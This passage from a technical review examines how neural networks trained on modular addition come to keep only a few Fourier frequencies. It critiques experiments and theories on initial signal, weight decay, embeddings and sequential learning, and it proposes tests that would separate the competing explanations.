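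They then changed the signal directly by taking the Fourier transform of an initial embedding, enlarging or shrinking one arbitrary frequency, and transforming back before training the network. The frequency nearly always survived when it started far above the average of the others, and rarely survived when it started far below. This is better evidence than the correlation because rescaling one frequency leaves everything else in the embedding unchanged, so the signal itself must affect survival, not just some other property that tends to accompany it.

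A third experiment used embeddings with two leading frequencies chosen at random. The first had signal s and the second rs, with r between 0 and 1. All other frequencies had a signal of 0.000001. The first frequency always survived, and the second survived more often as r increased.

Sometimes, however, one of the near-zero frequencies also grew and survived. Ding and colleagues don't explain this, but the architecture suggests a reason. Each number has its own vector, and the gradient on that vector depends on the output weights for the answers to sums that include that number. These weights start out random, so the gradients contain waves of every frequency, including those missing from the embedding. A frequency with no signal can therefore return while the MLP is still largely random. Returning should be much harder later, when the MLP's weights contain only a few frequencies.

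### Early growth

Ding and colleagues also tested whether frequencies whose signals grow quickly at the start of training are more likely to survive. They measured the change in each frequency's signal over each of the first four training steps. They call this change the initial gradient, but it includes the effect of weight decay as well as that of the loss. Every signal shrinks during these steps, and the frequencies whose signals shrink least survive most often.

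Early growth measures something beyond initial signal. Weight decay shrinks every signal by about 1%, so stronger frequencies lose more in absolute terms, and decay alone would make the strongest frequencies appear to grow the slowest. The differences in growth that favour survival must therefore come at least partly from the loss. In Ding and colleagues' data, frequencies with both a high initial signal and high early growth were the most likely to survive.

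Early growth, unlike the initial signal, was only measured and never manipulated, so its causal role is less certain. The MLP's starting weights might happen to suit a frequency, making it grow quickly at first and also helping it in later steps. Sager and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on neurons, in a network with one-hot inputs. Under ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused. When the researchers moved the size of each neuron's gradient a quarter of the way towards the layer's average, none did. A similar intervention on the frequencies of an embedding would test whether unequal growth causes some of them to die.

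### The classifier

Ding and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish surviving frequencies from dead ones using their initial signal and their growth at step 4. This classifier draws a straight line between the two groups in a plot of the two measures. It classified 83.8% of the frequencies correctly.

This number sounds high, but most frequencies die, so a rule that ignores the data and always predicts death also does well:

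| Survivors out of 29 | Accuracy of always predicting death |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% |

With an average of 4.7 survivors per run, the rule would score 83.8%. Ding and colleagues don't state the proportion of survivors in the classifier's data or whether they balanced the two classes. If they didn't balance them, the classifier may be no better than the rule.

If the classes were balanced, guessing would score 50%, and 83.8% would show that the two measures help predict which frequencies survive. Even then, the classifier wouldn't predict the final set very precisely. If it correctly identified 83.8% of both survivors and dead frequencies, then in a run with four survivors it would pick about seven frequencies, of which only three or four would survive.

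The accuracy therefore adds little information beyond the survival rates. It would be more useful to report how many of the classifier's four highest-ranked frequencies survive. Random picks would be right about 14% of the time.

### Starting with one or two frequencies

If a few frequencies are fitter than the rest, a network should be able to learn the task from those alone. Ding and colleagues first trained a network normally and noted which two frequencies had the largest signals at the end. They then went back to the initial embedding, set all frequencies except one or two to zero and trained again:

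| Frequencies in the initial embedding | Training | Frequencies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest survivor | Test loss stayed higher, with repeated spikes | 4 |
| The two strongest survivors | Test loss fell to about 10⁻⁷, sooner than in the normal run | 2 |
| One random frequency | The network struggled | At least 3 |
| Two random frequencies | The network struggled | At least 3 |

None of these runs ended with a single circle, and Ding and colleagues couldn't produce such a network in any other experiment. McCracken and colleagues later found a few, so single-circle networks are possible but evidently hard to reach, which makes sense given how small the margin of a single wave is.

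The run with the two strongest survivors shows that the third, fourth and fifth frequencies of a normal run aren't strictly necessary. Ding and colleagues suspect that networks tend toward some redundancy. They also conclude that the choice of frequencies isn't arbitrary, because the network could learn from those two frequencies but not from two random ones.

That conclusion needs some care because all frequencies are interchangeable at a prime modulus, so one can be fitter only in combination with a particular embedding, MLP and data split. The two strongest survivors had also already come through a full training run, which is how Frankle and Carbin identified winning tickets. Ding and colleagues similarly describe removing all other frequencies as a kind of training.

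The random pair may also have failed because it separates the right answer from the wrong ones poorly, regardless of its starting strength. With waves of height 1 at modulus 59, the margin between right and wrong answers ranges from 0.03, for a frequency and its double, to 0.34, and half of all pairs have a margin of 0.16 or less. A network that starts with a small-margin pair may need a third frequency even if both of its frequencies had a high initial signal. Ding and colleagues show one loss curve for each condition, which isn't enough to separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by starting from many random pairs and comparing pairs with similar margins but different initial signals.

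### From predators and prey to a linear system

The comparison with ecology led Ding and colleagues to look for equations that describe how the signals change together. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

On their own, prey multiply and predators die off. When the two species meet, prey die and predators multiply. The products xy represent this interaction.

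For the network, each signal takes the place of a population. Ding and colleagues let the rate of change of each signal depend on all 29 signals and on all 435 products of two signals, counting squares. This gives 464 coefficients per frequency and 13,456 in total. The equations fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but when the researchers used them to calculate whole trajectories, errors built up and the calculation soon became unstable. They attribute this to overfitting, as one would expect with so many coefficients.

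They then dropped all the products, which left

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^{29}a_{ij}x_j+b_i$$

This system has 30 coefficients per frequency and 870 in total. It has an exact solution,

$$x(t)=e^{At}x(0)+\left(e^{At}-I\right)A^{-1}b$$

where A is the matrix of the coefficients a. The solution followed the measured signals closely, both for surviving and for dead frequencies. Ding and colleagues also fitted the system with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The result was somewhat less accurate, but most of the coefficients in A were now zero. They read the remaining ones as interactions: some pairs of frequencies help each other, and others compete.

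The regression used only the first 1,000 steps because the loss gradient on the embedding peaks around step 100 and is close to zero after step 1,000. Later data would mostly have reflected weight decay.

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, every term in a species' growth rate contains its own population, so an extinct species stays extinct. The linear system lacks this property, so other frequencies can revive a signal that has fallen to zero. This agrees better with the restricted runs, in which frequencies came back after Ding and colleagues had removed them completely. But the linear system can also predict negative signals, which are impossible because a signal is a squared size.

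Ding and colleagues abandoned the ecologists' equations, and the matrix they fitted instead may not describe interactions. Their paper therefore doesn't support two claims in an online summary by IAIFI, an institute at MIT: that the dynamics follow the ecologists' equations, and that the interaction matrix gives "the full story".

### What a good fit shows about interaction

A simple example shows the problem with reading the coefficients as interactions. Suppose one signal decays as x = e^(−t) and another grows as y = 1 − e^(−t), and neither has any effect on the other. Both of these equations describe y perfectly:

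$$\frac{dy}{dt}=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=1-y$$

The first equation suggests that x makes y grow, while the second contains no interaction. Since y always equals 1 − x in these data, regression cannot determine which equation is right. Lasso would choose based on the size of the coefficients, which has nothing to do with cause and effect.

The network's 29 signals pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. They are smooth curves, and most of them fall in much the same way. A sum of 29 smooth curves with freely chosen weights can approximate the slope of almost any other smooth curve. Having 1,000 time steps helps less than you might expect, because each signal hardly changes from one step to the next.

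The linear system can fit a dead frequency without any interactions between frequencies. If weight decay alone acts on the frequency, its signal obeys dx/dt = −0.01x, with time counted in steps, and the system can reproduce this exactly with one coefficient. A good fit for the 24 or more frequencies that die is therefore weak evidence that other frequencies drove them out.

A better test would compare the full system with one in which each frequency depends only on itself. That version has two coefficients per frequency, or 58 in total. If the full system predicted the signals of new runs much better, that would be some evidence that its additional 812 coefficients describe interactions. Ding and colleagues don't report this comparison.

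The symmetry between frequencies provides another test of whether the coefficients describe real interactions. Relabelling the numbers can turn frequencies 1 and 2 into 3 and 6, or into any other frequency and its double. If the interactions are real, the average effect of a frequency on its double over many runs should be the same for all 29 such pairs. Coefficients that reflect only accidental curve shapes in one run should match this pattern no better than chance.

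Ding and colleagues further weaken the case for interaction by noting that a linear system isn't very surprising if the network is wide enough for the neural tangent kernel to describe it. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In extremely wide networks, each weight barely moves, so the kernel stays nearly constant. With squared error as the loss, the outputs then follow linear differential equations. If width alone can make the dynamics linear, a good linear fit provides little evidence about whether frequencies compete.

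The theory probably does not apply here, though. The hidden layers have only 100 neurons, the loss is cross-entropy, and a signal is the square of a weight rather than an output. Most importantly, weight decay moves the weights far from their starting values during the 1,000 steps of the fit. A simpler explanation for why the linear system works is that the curves are smooth.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) calculates the kernel from a network's current weights at successive points in training, instead of assuming that it stays constant. The same measurement in the MLPs of Ding and colleagues would show how much the kernel changes over the first 1,000 steps.

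### Better evidence of competition

Together, two of Ding and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing than the differential equations. When they gave one frequency a much weaker signal than the others, it rarely survived. When they removed all frequencies but one, some of the removed frequencies grew back from zero and survived. So a frequency that starts weak usually dies out when there are many stronger ones, but not when there is only one, which means its survival must depend on what else is in the embedding.

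The frequencies may affect each other simply because they all reduce the same loss. Once a few have grown enough to fit the training data, little error remains, and the gradient becomes small for every frequency. Weight decay then removes those that haven't yet become established. This explanation fits the observation that the embedding's gradient almost disappears by step 1,000, as well as the restricted runs, in which a single circle left enough error for others to grow. It doesn't require particular pairs of frequencies to help or suppress each other.

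Later theory supports the idea that frequencies grow independently at first, though only for networks with one-hot inputs and small starting weights. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive equations in which a frequency's early growth in a neuron depends only on that neuron's weights at the same frequency. Weight decay acts as a threshold, and frequencies that don't grow soon enough fade away. He and colleagues reach a similar result and show that each neuron settles on the frequency with the best combination of initial strength and phase misalignment. Ding and colleagues didn't measure phase misalignment, which can't be determined from the embedding alone. This may be one reason networks with the same embedding but different MLPs kept different frequencies.

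These theories don't carry over directly to a learned embedding. With one-hot inputs, a neuron can change its response to one frequency without changing its response to the others. In the network of Ding and colleagues, a neuron responds to all frequencies through the same 128 weights, so adjusting them for one frequency can also change the response to another. This effect is probably small at the start, because the directions of different frequencies in a random 128-entry embedding are nearly perpendicular. The starting weights are also large enough that, if the neurons use ReLU, the initial logits typically have sizes in the hundreds, whereas the theories assume they are close to zero.

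Other work confirms that the starting embedding matters, but it measures the speed of learning, not the choice of frequencies. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trained networks at modulus 113 with different embeddings and found that the choice of embedding strongly affected training. An embedding from a smaller, weaker network sped up grokking, even though that network hadn't fully learned to generalize. The run that began with the two strongest survivors was faster than normal, perhaps for a similar reason, since its embedding also contained information from earlier training.

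The order of the training examples, like the starting weights, may give a frequency a head start. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained networks on examples in a fixed order and found that periodic patterns in that order determined which frequency led in the embedding. With one ordering, frequency 101 had the largest signal by the third pass through the data. With a fixed random ordering, frequency 2205 led by the seventh pass, but frequency 3234 had overtaken it by the end. These networks used a much larger modulus and finished with about 40 strong frequencies, so they aren't directly comparable to the MLPs at modulus 59.

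## Frequencies learned one after another

Frequencies in a network affect each other at least partly because they all reduce the same loss. Theorists can follow this effect throughout training in a two-layer network that starts with very small weights. The loss of such a network often falls in sharp drops separated by long flat stretches. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) explains why, and predicts that in modular addition each drop comes from learning a new frequency.

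### Dormant and active neurons

The theory divides the neurons into two groups. Dormant neurons have weights near zero and contribute almost nothing to the output, while active neurons produce nearly all of it. The residual r is the target minus the output of the active neurons. The utility of a dormant neuron with weights θ and output f measures how well its output matches the residual, averaged over all inputs:

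$$U(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[\langle f(a,b;\theta),\,r(a,b)\rangle\big]$$

Enlarging a neuron with high utility lowers the loss.

Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, each dormant neuron's weights rotate in the direction that raises its utility, and they grow faster the higher its utility is. The dormant neurons don't influence each other, because none is large enough to change the residual. The loss stays flat until one neuron's weights reach a size of about 1 and it becomes active.

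In the second step, the active neurons together minimize the cost function, which is the squared error of their combined output:

$$L(\Theta_A)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\Big\|y(a,b)-\sum_{i\in A}f_i(a,b)\Big\|^2$$

Here y is the target and A is the set of active neurons. The loss drops until these neurons settle. The dormant neurons then start again on the new, smaller residual. The cycle repeats until the loss reaches a minimum or no dormant neurons are left.

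This procedure approximates gradient flow. Kunin and colleagues prove that the two agree in the limit as the starting weights go to zero for a much simpler linear network, but they do not prove this for modular addition.

### An encoding with unequal frequencies

Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a fixed list x of p numbers, shifted cyclically by a places. One-hot inputs are the special case in which x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that every frequency has equal strength. The network receives the lists for a and b and has to output the list for a + b. It has the same quadratic neurons as the network of Morwani and colleagues, with weights u, v and w, and trains on the complete table.

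Shifting a list changes the phases of its waves but not their heights, so each frequency k has a fixed strength |x̂(k)|, the size of its Fourier coefficient in x. With the average of x subtracted, a neuron's utility at the start of training is, for odd p,

$$U=\frac{4}{p^3}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}|\hat x(k)|^3\,|\hat u(k)|\,|\hat v(k)|\,|\hat w(k)|\,\cos\big(\varphi_u+\varphi_v-\varphi_w-\varphi_x\big)$$

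where the phases are those at frequency k. This is nearly the sum that Morwani and colleagues maximize in their margin proof, but each frequency now has the weight |x̂(k)|³. Two of the three powers come from the inputs and one from the target. As in that proof, a neuron does best with all its weight on one frequency. The best choice is now the strongest frequency of x.

For the second step, Kunin and colleagues assume that a whole group of neurons with this frequency becomes active at once, although in their general theory neurons activate one at a time. They prove that six or more such neurons, with suitably spread phases, can exactly reproduce the target's wave at that frequency. The residual then no longer contains that wave, and the next-strongest frequency has the highest remaining utility. Groups with different frequencies don't interfere with each other, because their output waves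 are perpendicular.

The predicted order is therefore from the strongest frequency to the weakest. If ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are the frequencies in that order, the loss after the first n of them is

$$\ell_n=\frac1p\sum_{i>n}|\hat x(\xi_i)|^2$$

Weak frequencies also take much longer to appear. For a dormant neuron of a given size, the minimum wait is proportional to 1/|x̂(k)|³, so halving a frequency's strength multiplies that minimum by eight. The result assumes at least 3p neurons, enough for six at each frequency.

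Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction at p = 20 with 18 neurons. Their list x contained only frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. By the formula, the loss should start at 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its training curves closely followed a numerical run of the two-step procedure from the same starting weights. The neurons formed groups by frequency, and the phases within each group spread out. This supports the theory well, but it comes from one example in which each frequency is twice as strong as the next.

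### Data or chance

An encoding whose frequencies have unequal strengths breaks the relabelling symmetry, because renaming the numbers would turn x into a different list. The data can then determine which frequency the network learns first, and the order can be the same in every run. The encoding also determines which frequencies the network needs, since the three in the example are enough to bring the loss to zero. With one-hot inputs, every frequency has strength 1, so the order again depends on the initialization.

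The change from chance to data is more gradual than the theorem of Kunin and colleagues implies. They claim that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency, so that almost every dormant neuron would end up there. That is incorrect. Take a neuron in their example that has only frequency 3, and move a share s of its squared weight to the stronger frequency 1. With well-aligned phases, its utility changes by the factor

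$$(1-s)^{3/2}+8\,s^{3/2}$$

This factor falls at first and starts to rise only when s exceeds 1/65, or about 1.5%. A neuron almost purely at frequency 3 will therefore stay there while it is dormant. Every frequency in x is a local maximum, and a neuron's starting weights determine which one it approaches.

The starting size also matters. If a dormant neuron's three waves have equal height h and aligned phases, the height grows as

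$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\lambda h^2,\qquad h(t)=\frac{h_0}{1-\lambda h_0 t}$$

where λ is proportional to |x̂(k)|³. The height would become infinite at time 1/(λh₀). A neuron that starts 10% larger gets there 9% sooner, however small all the starting weights are. In a two-layer linear network, growth is exponential instead, and such differences become negligible compared with the total wait as the starting weights shrink.

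*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to products of several elements in any finite group. It proves that a two-layer network learns one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on the Fourier strengths of the encoding. However, the proof gives each neuron its own learning rate, which is higher when the neuron's weights are smaller. For sums of two numbers, this makes growth exponential, which removes most of the advantage of starting larger. The result therefore doesn't guarantee the same order under ordinary gradient flow.

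Frequencies can also appear one after another in networks that these theories don't cover. In one run from *The Order Is The Message*, the order of the training examples gave frequency 101 its early lead, and the 14 strongest frequencies at the end were all in the predicted harmonic series of 101. With a fixed random order, the later frequencies followed no such series.

### Greedy matching

For a closely related network, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, prove what ordinary gradient flow does from start to finish. Each neuron multiplies its two input weights instead of squaring their sum:

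$$\text{output}(c)=\sum_m u_m(a)\,v_m(b)\,w_m(c)$$

The inputs are one-hot, the loss is the squared error over the complete table, and the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution and multiplied by a scale σ, and the theorem describes the limit as σ goes to zero.

The target is a p × p × p block of numbers, called a tensor. With complex numbers, it splits into p equally strong parts:

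$$[c=a+b]=\frac1p\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}e^{2\pi ika/p}\,e^{2\pi ikb/p}\,e^{-2\pi ikc/p}$$

Each part is a function of a times a function of b times a function of c, so a single neuron with complex weights can produce it. A tensor that splits into perpendicular products like this is called diagonal. The parts for k and p−k count separately, and k = 0 also counts as a part.

For each neuron and part, the clock is the time at which the neuron would become large at that part if nothing else interfered. It depends on the starting sizes and phases of the neuron's three coefficients at k. If the phases are badly aligned, the coefficients shrink before they grow, which delays the neuron. In a diagonal target with unequal parts, the clock is also inversely proportional to the part's strength.

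The theorem turns these clocks into a simple rule. Go through them from earliest to latest, and match a neuron with a part whenever neither already has a partner. For almost every set of starting weights, the network's output converges, between jumps, to the sum of the parts matched so far. Here is an invented example with three neurons and three parts:

| | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
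| Neuron 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Neuron 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Neuron 1 learns part A at time 2. The clocks at times 3, 4 and 5 have no effect, because each involves neuron 1 or part A. Neuron 3 learns part B at time 6, and neuron 2 learns part C at time 7. The remaining clocks don't restart after a match.

In modular addition, all parts have the same strength, so the neurons learn them in random order. Each part learned lowers the loss by 1/p of the initial loss. No two neurons learn the same part, and if there are more than p neurons, the extra ones stay near zero.

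When the parts are unequal, both strength and chance affect which is learned first. A dormant neuron in the quadratic network of Kunin and colleagues grows by the same equations, with |x̂(k)|³ as the strength. A rough calculation from the distribution of the clocks suggests that, with 100 neurons and two frequencies whose |x̂(k)| differ by 2%, the weaker one would activate first in about a third of runs, compared with only 1–2% of runs if they differ by 10%. In the example where |x̂(k)| is 10, 5 and 2.5, the clocks differ by factors of eight, so a reversal is practically impossible.

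Yarotsky and colleagues also derive the loss curve for large p. When the network has as many neurons as parts, the unlearned fraction is 1/(1+s), where s is the average number of clocks per neuron that have run out. A network with p = 128, 128 neurons and σ = 0.005 followed this curve closely. The network learns most parts in quick succession after a long delay. By their formula for p = 128, the loss takes only about a quarter longer to fall to 20% of its initial value than to fall to 80%.

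### Several neurons at one frequency

The theorem doesn't cover networks with real weights, which are the usual kind. In these networks, k and p−k combine into the single wave cos ω(a+b−c). Yarotsky and colleagues prove that producing this wave exactly takes three of their multiplying neurons. One neuron can remove at most a quarter of the squared error at that frequency. Two can come arbitrarily close to removing three quarters, but only as their weights grow without limit.

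Several neurons therefore have to share a frequency. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues has six quadratic neurons per frequency because each frequency needs three multiplications, and two quadratic neurons can replace each multiplication, as in the construction of Morwani and colleagues. Even in the complex network, a frequency takes two neurons if k and p−k count as one frequency, as they do elsewhere.

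In a simulation with real weights, p = 5 and seven neurons, the network learned each of its two frequencies in three stages. The stages alternated between the frequencies, so the network started learning the second before it had finished the first. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this happens generally. If they are right, the assumption that a whole group activates and settles before the next one starts is unrealistic when frequencies are equally strong.

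### Stopping early and too few neurons

Both theories imply that a network learns fewer frequencies if training stops early. If the frequencies have clearly unequal strengths, it learns the strongest ones, and with one-hot inputs it learns a random selection. One fully learned frequency is enough for perfect accuracy at a prime modulus, but at p = 113 it removes only 1/56 of the squared error that the 56 frequencies account for. Stopping at perfect accuracy could therefore leave a network with very few frequencies, while stopping at a low squared error would leave it with nearly all of them.

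Neither paper tests early stopping as a way to get a small set of frequencies. Kunin and colleagues show their network's outputs at four points in training, each closer to the target than the last. Both papers train on the complete table, so they don't address whether a network stopped early would generalize to hidden pairs.

The choice of loss limits what these results imply for sparse networks. Under squared error, the error at an unlearned frequency remains until some neurons learn it. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues and the MLPs of Ding and colleagues use cross-entropy, under which a few large-amplitude waves can leave almost no gradient for other frequencies. A network that learns one frequency at a time could then stop after a few, but neither theory covers this case. Cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee a small set, since the one-hot network of He and colleagues used it and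 kept all 11 frequencies.

Having too few neurons also limits the number of frequencies a network learns. By the matching theorem, a complex-valued network with fewer than p neurons learns exactly as many parts as it has neurons. If the parts differ in strength, the ones it learns need not be the strongest. With half as many neurons as parts, the network would learn both k and p−k for only about a quarter of the frequencies, and only one of them for about half. A narrow real-valued network might similarly end up with several incomplete frequencies instead of a few complete ones.

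This prediction is also untested. All the networks trained in the two papers have enough neurons for their targets, and Yarotsky and colleagues' half-width curve comes from simulating the matching rule, not from training a network. A lack of neurons also seems unlikely to explain the small frequency sets in earlier experiments, since even one 100-neuron layer of Ding and colleagues' MLPs could fit 16 frequencies at six neurons each.

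## What reduces the number of surviving frequencies

The modulus, the embedding, the learning rule and the strength of weight decay affect how many frequencies become established before the decay removes the rest.

### Modulus and embedding width

Ding and colleagues varied the modulus while keeping 128 embedding entries per number, and averaged the number of surviving frequencies over 100 random runs. More frequencies survived with larger prime moduli. When they included composite moduli, in a range from 17 to 97, the number varied more from one modulus to the next but still tended to rise with the modulus.

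Ding and colleagues' result fits the margin argument, since a larger modulus has more wrong answers to separate from the right one. Their range of moduli is too narrow to confirm that the number of surviving frequencies grows with the logarithm of p, because ln p rises by a factor of only 1.6 between 17 and 97. But Ding and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, while McCracken and colleagues changed weight decay and width along with the modulus in their much wider sweep, so Ding and colleagues' result is better evidence that the modulus itself matters. The number of training pairs still grew with the modulus, from 231 at p = 17 to 7,527 at p = 97.

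When they then kept the modulus fixed and widened the embedding from 16 to 128 entries per number, more frequencies again survived. The margin argument can't explain this, because the task stayed the same. Ding and colleagues compare embedding entries to the resources of an ecosystem, where a richer environment supports more species. They suggest that the extra circles are redundant copies of the computation, which may make a network more robust but less efficient and harder to interpret.

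A lack of dimensions can't fully explain why so few frequencies survive. Each frequency's circle takes up two dimensions, so even a 16-dimensional vector has room for eight circles at right angles to each other. Yet usually only three to five survive in 128 dimensions.

A simpler explanation is that the frequencies' initial signals are less equal in a narrow embedding. At p = 59, the strongest frequency typically starts about 57% above the average signal when the embedding has 16 entries, compared with 19% when it has 128. Since a weak initial signal lowers a frequency's chance of survival, a narrow embedding could lose more frequencies for this reason alone. One could test this by giving all frequencies the same initial signal at each width and counting the survivors again.

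Width also changes the initial size of the sums that the first-layer neurons compute. Ding and colleagues draw all weights from the same distribution, so these sums start about 2.8 times as large with 128 entries as with 16.

### Weight decay

The same researchers also varied weight decay. Without weight decay, all frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As they increased it, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell.

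However, for Ding and colleagues, surviving only means keeping a large signal in the embedding, so a frequency can survive without the network using it. Every frequency has such a signal at the start, and without weight decay nothing systematically removes it. Their learning rate of 0.01 and 30,000 training steps determine how much signal remains at a frequency that the loss leaves alone:

| Weight decay setting | Signal left after training |
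|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 94% |
| 0.001 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 (their default) | practically none |

When weight decay is weak, the number of surviving frequencies therefore includes some that it has not had time to remove. Deleting each frequency from the trained network would distinguish these leftovers from the key frequencies. Above a weight decay of about 0.02, leftovers are negligible, so any further fall in the count must have another cause.

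Stronger weight decay may leave fewer frequencies because it gives a weak frequency less time to grow before it disappears. The theory of Wang and colleagues treats weight decay as a threshold of this kind. Spreading the weights over many frequencies also increases the penalty on their squares, which favours a small set. This is a less obvious cause of a gradual fall in the number of frequencies, because the best set hardly depends on the penalty's strength as long as the penalty is weak.

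The one-hot network that He and colleagues trained on the complete table also kept every frequency and got every pair right, so keeping every frequency isn't what stops a network from generalizing. The difference is that its weights contain clean waves, while the embedding of the MLP without weight decay still contains much of its random starting pattern. That MLP's starting weights are also large, which could help it fit the training data without learning useful waves. The two results aren't fully comparable, because training on the complete table leaves no hidden pairs to test.

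Weight decay can also reduce the number of frequencies only so far before training fails. Manir and Rupa report that their networks at p = 97 grokked only within a narrow range of settings. Five four-layer MLPs with GELU, a width of 256 and a weight decay of 0.002 all failed to grok within 400,000 steps. Manir and Rupa think the decay kept these networks from memorizing their training data. Five others with a weight decay of 0.0005 all grokked, but they also had twice the width and three times the learning rate, so weight decay may not be the only reason for the difference.

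### Three stages in a one-hot network

He and colleagues also trained their one-hot network at p = 23 on a random 75% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2.0. They divide the run into three stages.

In the first phase, which lasts about 2,200 steps, the network memorizes its training data. It starts with pairs that appear there in both orders, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3). By step 1,000 it gets these right, but its accuracy on training pairs that appear in only one order has dropped to zero. It then memorizes those too. Test accuracy reaches about 70% without real generalization, because the network adds the contributions of its two inputs and so must give the same answer for (3, 8) and (8, 3). About 72% of the test pairs have a mirror image in the training data, and the network fails on the rest.

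By then, each neuron has started to develop a dominant frequency, mixed with noise at other frequencies. In the second stage, the loss gradient keeps enlarging the dominant waves while weight decay shrinks the minor ones. The total size of the weights still grows, and the test loss falls sharply.

The third stage begins around step 10,000. The training loss is now close to zero, so weight decay becomes the main force. The weights shrink, the remaining noise slowly disappears, and test accuracy gradually rises to 100%.

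The weight decay of 2.0 in this run is weak in practice because He and colleagues use a step size of only 0.0001. It removes 0.02% of each weight per step, compared with 0.5% for Ding and colleagues' setting of 0.5. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would keep about 64% of its size at step 2,200 and 14% at step 10,000. The minor frequencies fade over roughly the same period.

### Pruning a neuron or losing a frequency

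In the run, minor frequencies disappear from individual neurons, but a frequency that disappears from one neuron can remain in others. Suppose two neurons start with the same mixture of frequencies 2 and 5. If one keeps only 2 and the other keeps only 5, each has lost a frequency, but the network still has both.

He and colleagues measure sparsity with the inverse participation ratio. It is 1 divided by the effective number, calculated from the squares of a single neuron's Fourier coefficients, with sine and cosine parts counted separately. The ratio is large when a few coefficients contain most of the neuron's weight. They average it over all neurons, so the average rises as each neuron becomes purer, but it can't distinguish neurons that together cover all 11 frequencies from neurons that all share one.

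They also show the Fourier coefficients of 20 of the neurons during training. That sample is too small to show whether a frequency has vanished from the network. Even if all 11 frequencies were equally common, a random sample of 20 neurons would miss one or two of them on average.

The split-data run is therefore evidence that frequencies are pruned within individual neurons, but not that the network loses any. With 512 neurons, each frequency has about 47 neurons on average, and the network would lose a frequency only if all of its neurons switched to another one or faded away. Counting the neurons for each frequency at the end of each stage would show whether this happens.

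The much larger set of runs in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) could also show whether weight decay can remove a frequency from a one-hot network. The paper trains a one-hot ReLU network with 256 neurons at p = 23, using 368 of the 529 pairs. Its 7,560 runs cover every combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay settings, all from the same initialization, and it classifies them by whether accuracy exceeds 90%. The test would be to count the frequencies in runs with the same learning rate but different weight decay. However, these runs use squared error, which leaves an error at any missing frequency and so favors keeping all of them more than cross-entropy would.

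### The shared embedding

A learned embedding gives weight decay a way to remove a frequency from every neuron at once. Let E(t) be the embedding vector for the number t, and let w be the weights with which a neuron reads that vector. The neuron's response to t is w·E(t), so the Fourier coefficient of its response at frequency k is

$$\hat r(k)=w\cdot F_k,\qquad F_k=\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}E(t)\,e^{-2\pi ikt/p}$$

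All neurons share the vector F. If F shrinks to zero at some frequency, no choice of w can recover that frequency. In a one-hot network, each neuron has its own coefficient at every frequency, so a frequency can fade from one neuron and remain in another.

At first, neurons that share a 128-entry embedding have nearly as much variety in the frequencies they favour as neurons with one-hot inputs. This is because the starting signals in the embedding vary by only about 9% between frequencies, while a neuron's squared response to a frequency, with random reading weights, varies by about 100% from neuron to neuron.

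The shared embedding matters more once training begins. If many neurons use a frequency, their gradients add up and strengthen that frequency in the embedding. This increases every neuron's response to it, including neurons that initially responded most to another frequency. Weak frequencies get less reinforcement from the gradients and decay. A one-hot network has no shared embedding, so its neurons can't influence each other this way, although they still affect each other through the loss.

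The random variation between neurons doesn't cancel completely either. Averaged over the 100 neurons in the first layer of Ding and colleagues' MLPs, the squared response to a frequency still varies by about 10%, similar to the initial variation in the embedding. This would help explain why MLPs with the same embedding but different starting weights can keep different frequencies.

The best evidence that an embedding reduces the number of frequencies is still McCracken and colleagues' comparison. Adding an embedding to a one-hot network sharply reduced the number of frequencies while the other settings stayed the same.

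But that comparison doesn't show that sharing is the cause, because an embedding also adds another set of weights, which puts solutions with many frequencies at a greater disadvantage. Adding a second hidden layer instead had a similar effect, even though each first-layer neuron still had its own weights for every number. So a network can lose frequencies without a shared embedding. Some other form of sharing could still play a role, since the second-layer neurons share the first layer's outputs.

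The frozen-embedding runs of Ding and colleagues offer another way to test the explanation, because a frozen embedding never loses a frequency. If MLPs trained on a wide frozen embedding use nearly all frequencies in their logits, that would support the idea that networks normally lose frequencies because those frequencies fade from the embedding. If the MLPs use only a few, the later layers must be selecting them.

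Two further experiments would separate the remaining explanations:

- **Private embeddings.** Each neuron gets its own embedding table, so the network keeps the additional set of weights but no longer shares it. If all frequencies return, sharing is the likely cause.
- **No decay on the embedding.** Weight decay acts only on the later layers, and the researcher counts frequencies in the logits instead of the embedding. If the number still falls, fading from the embedding isn't the main cause.

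Running both at p = 23 with 512 neurons would also allow a direct comparison with the network that kept all 11 frequencies.

### Equal gradients for every neuron

The learning rule can also change how many frequencies a network relies on. The evidence comes from Sager and colleagues, who trained networks with one-hot inputs and two hidden layers on 60% of the pairs at p = 31. Their method, credit equalization, rescales the gradients for the first hidden layer's incoming weights so that every neuron's gradient has the same size but keeps its direction.

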